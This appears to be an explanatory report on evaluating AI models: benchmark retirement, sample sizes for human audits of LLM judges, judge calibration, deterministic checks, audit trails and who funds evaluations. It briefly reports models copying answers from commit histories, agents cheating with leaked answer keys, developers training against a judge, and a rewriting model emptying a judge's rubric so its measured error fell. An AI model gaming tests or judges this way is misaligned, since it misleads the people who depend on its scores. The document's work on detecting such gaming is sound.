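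OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to that benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, less than five months after the recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

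Retiring a benchmark interrupts the record of progress, since 80 percent on the old one doesn't mean the same as 80 percent on its replacement. Doing it carefully also takes a lot of work. In the second audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks.

As of 2026, MLCommons was still building the first parts of a system that would retire individual prompts instead of whole benchmarks. The system would replace a prompt when, for example, it no longer separates strong models from weak ones or nearly every model passes it. After each change, the system would check that the remaining prompts still cover every hazard and have a similar spread of difficulty. This should make scores easier to compare over time.

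### How many human verdicts an audit needs

A human audit compares the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers. The number of answers required follows from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)².

The gap is the smallest average difference between judge and human verdicts that the audit should detect. The 1.96 comes from a 5 percent two-sided test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no gap. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, the chance that the audit detects a gap of that size.

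Suppose verdicts are pass or fail. For 15 percent of all answers, the judge gives a pass and people give a fail, and for another 10 percent the reverse is true. The judge's pass rate is 5 points higher than people's, and the standard deviation of the difference between their verdicts is about 0.5. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.5 / 0.05)² = 784 answers.

| Gap to detect | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 |
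| 5 points | 784 |
| 2.5 points | 3,136 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

If each answer takes a reviewer ten minutes, 784 answers take about 130 hours. The judge's error rates can differ between models, so the operator needs to audit each one separately, which takes about 2,600 hours per round for 20 models. Checking whether the judge favors one model over another requires more answers per model, because both estimates contain random error. Detecting a 5-point difference between the judge's errors on two models would require about 1,568 answers from each, assuming the errors are unrelated.

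The 1-point row is the discouraging one because top models are often about that close. Audits of a practical size can detect a judge that badly misranks models, but they can't confirm the order of models that are nearly equal.

An operator can save some effort by choosing which answers people review. MLCommons has people review cases where its judge has low confidence. That makes sense for ambiguous prompts, but it could miss deceptive answers that the judge confidently gives top marks. To catch gaming, an audit should also include a random sample and extra high-scoring answers. The operator must then give the oversampled answers less weight when estimating the judge's average error.

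Human verdicts are also an imperfect reference. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a benchmark on which people agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 to 0.82. Agreement involving LLM judges was lower, at 0.61.

### Calibrating a judge and checking it again

Calibration uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a much larger set of judge scores. Landesberg and Narayan's method has four main steps:

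1. A cheap judge scores every answer.
2. People, or another trusted source, label a small sample of answers from one reference model.
3. The evaluator fits a curve that converts each judge score into the label it predicts. The curve can also take an answer's length into account.
4. The evaluator applies the curve to all the models' answers and averages the results for each model.

If answers that the judge scores at 90 have an average trusted label of 75, the curve turns a 90 into a 75.

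In the main experiment, the five Llama versions each answered 4,961 prompts, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels in place of people. With labels for 5 percent of the reference model's answers, the method ranked 99 percent of model pairs correctly, at about one-fourteenth the cost of having GPT-5 score everything.

Calibration raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 91 to 94 percent on average across all sample sizes, because the raw scores already ordered these models well. It improved the scores themselves much more, cutting the typical error from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without calibration, the 95 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value.

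A curve fitted to one model's answers may not suit another's. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting about 50 to 200 fresh trusted labels for each model, and again in each new period, to check whether the curve's predictions match the labels on average. Two new versions and a repeat of the reference version passed. The deliberately unhelpful version failed, because the calibrated score overstated its quality by 0.31. It still ranked last, but an error that large would determine the order of closely matched models.

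These checks need fewer labels than the 784 above only if the curve predicts the labels well. Detecting a 5-point error takes 196 labels if the differences between predictions and labels have a standard deviation of 0.25. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a check with 100 labels can reliably detect only errors of about 14 points or more.

Repeating the check matters most when developers compete for the judge's scores. Suppose answers that score 90 are worth 75 this year. A developer then trains a model to write answers that also score 90 but are worth only 50. The old curve still converts their scores to 75, and the narrow confidence interval makes that wrong estimate look precise.

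A calibration curve can also go out of date because the models have really improved. In a separate test on pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve to a sample with 30 percent positive labels and applied it to data with 51 percent. The estimates were 14 points too low. The simpler correction for a judge's error rates, described earlier, stayed within 1 point, although it was much less precise when the two samples matched. Calibrating on answers from last year's models could therefore lead to scores that are too low for better models this year.

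Wahi rewrote a judge's instructions instead of fitting a curve and had a similar problem. A judge tuned on 15 software directories matched human experts' scores 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54, where a model had supplied most of the reference scores, agreement fell to 51.9 percent.

### Deterministic checks alongside the judge

A program can test some requirements without a judge, such as whether code runs, a file opens or a cited document exists, and persuasive writing won't change the result. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends using LLM judges only for what a program can't compute. In one of its tests, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even with its randomness setting at zero.

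Wahi built this principle into the system that rewrites agents' instructions. Ordinary software first rejects any proposed change that breaks a fixed rule, such as a limit on the number of edits or a ban on telling the agent to read files. A second model then reviews the remaining changes, but it can't overrule a rejection. If a change passes both checks, the system applies it, reruns the tests, and undoes it if the agent's pass rate falls.

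Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. In six of those cases, the reviewing model had approved a change that made the results worse. One of these changes cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The software checks used almost no resources, while a full run of the largest test set used about 45 million tokens. The final test run still relied on an LLM judge for some scores, so it could miss changes that the judge wrongly scored as improvements.

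After the faulty contract case exposed cheating, Wahi began planting impossible cases, called canaries. These catch agents that use leaked answer keys, but not agents that get higher scores from the judge because of their style.

Deterministic checks can be wrong too, as the two audits of programming benchmarks show, so someone still has to verify that they measure the right thing. In an early version of Wahi's system, a rewriting model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. Because human scores averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best version. A person noticed the mistake.

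### Publishing an audit trail

Outsiders can judge a score better if they can see how the evaluator checked it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." For a programming benchmark, the trail would include how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the evaluator did to limit leaks, and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants the same disclosures for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all.

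OpenAI's two audits fell short of this standard. The company published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't remove the flawed tasks and recalculate the scores.

For an LLM judge, a useful trail would also include the judge's exact version and instructions, the date of its last human audit, and the error found for each model. Some of this would help developers exploit the judge. The US standards agency NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. It also suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts describe how they reviewed them for cheating. An operator could similarly publish the size of a judge's errors immediately and release the answers that exposed them only after replacing the judge.

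### Who should run and pay for the judge

Secrecy makes the choice of operator more important, because outsiders have to trust whoever holds the prompts and the judge. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, competed on it, audited it and announced its retirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and later withdrew its own recommendation, so the audits don't look like a simple attack on competitors. But a company in that position can still choose when to audit a test and which one to recommend next.

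An operator that doesn't compete with the companies it scores may still depend on them. If developers pay for evaluations, the operator has a reason not to upset them. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict because they earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. MLCommons is a nonprofit, but its community includes AI companies, and it needs providers' permission to run its tests. If the users of the scores pay instead, the operator has more reason to be accurate, but it may want to keep its best data private for paying customers. Public or charitable funding avoids both problems, provided it lasts. Having every developer pay into a shared fund, without any say over who does the testing, would also weaken the link between payment and results.

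Whoever pays will need to cover human audits as well as the judge's running costs. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, the judge calls alone cost more than twice as much as the work they evaluated. Developers also have an easier task than benchmark builders. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the methods for raising a score are much better understood than those for building a meaningful benchmark.

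An independent operator still needs a judge model, and the strongest models come from companies on the leaderboard. *Beyond Leaderboards* advises using a judge from a different family when comparing vendors, but one of its own tests used a judge from the same family as a competitor. The company that owns a closed judge can also change or withdraw it. An operator can keep a permanent copy of an open-weight judge, but developers can download the same model and train against it. Fine-tuning the copy in private, as MLCommons did, makes this harder, though the fine-tuned judge may keep the original's weaknesses.
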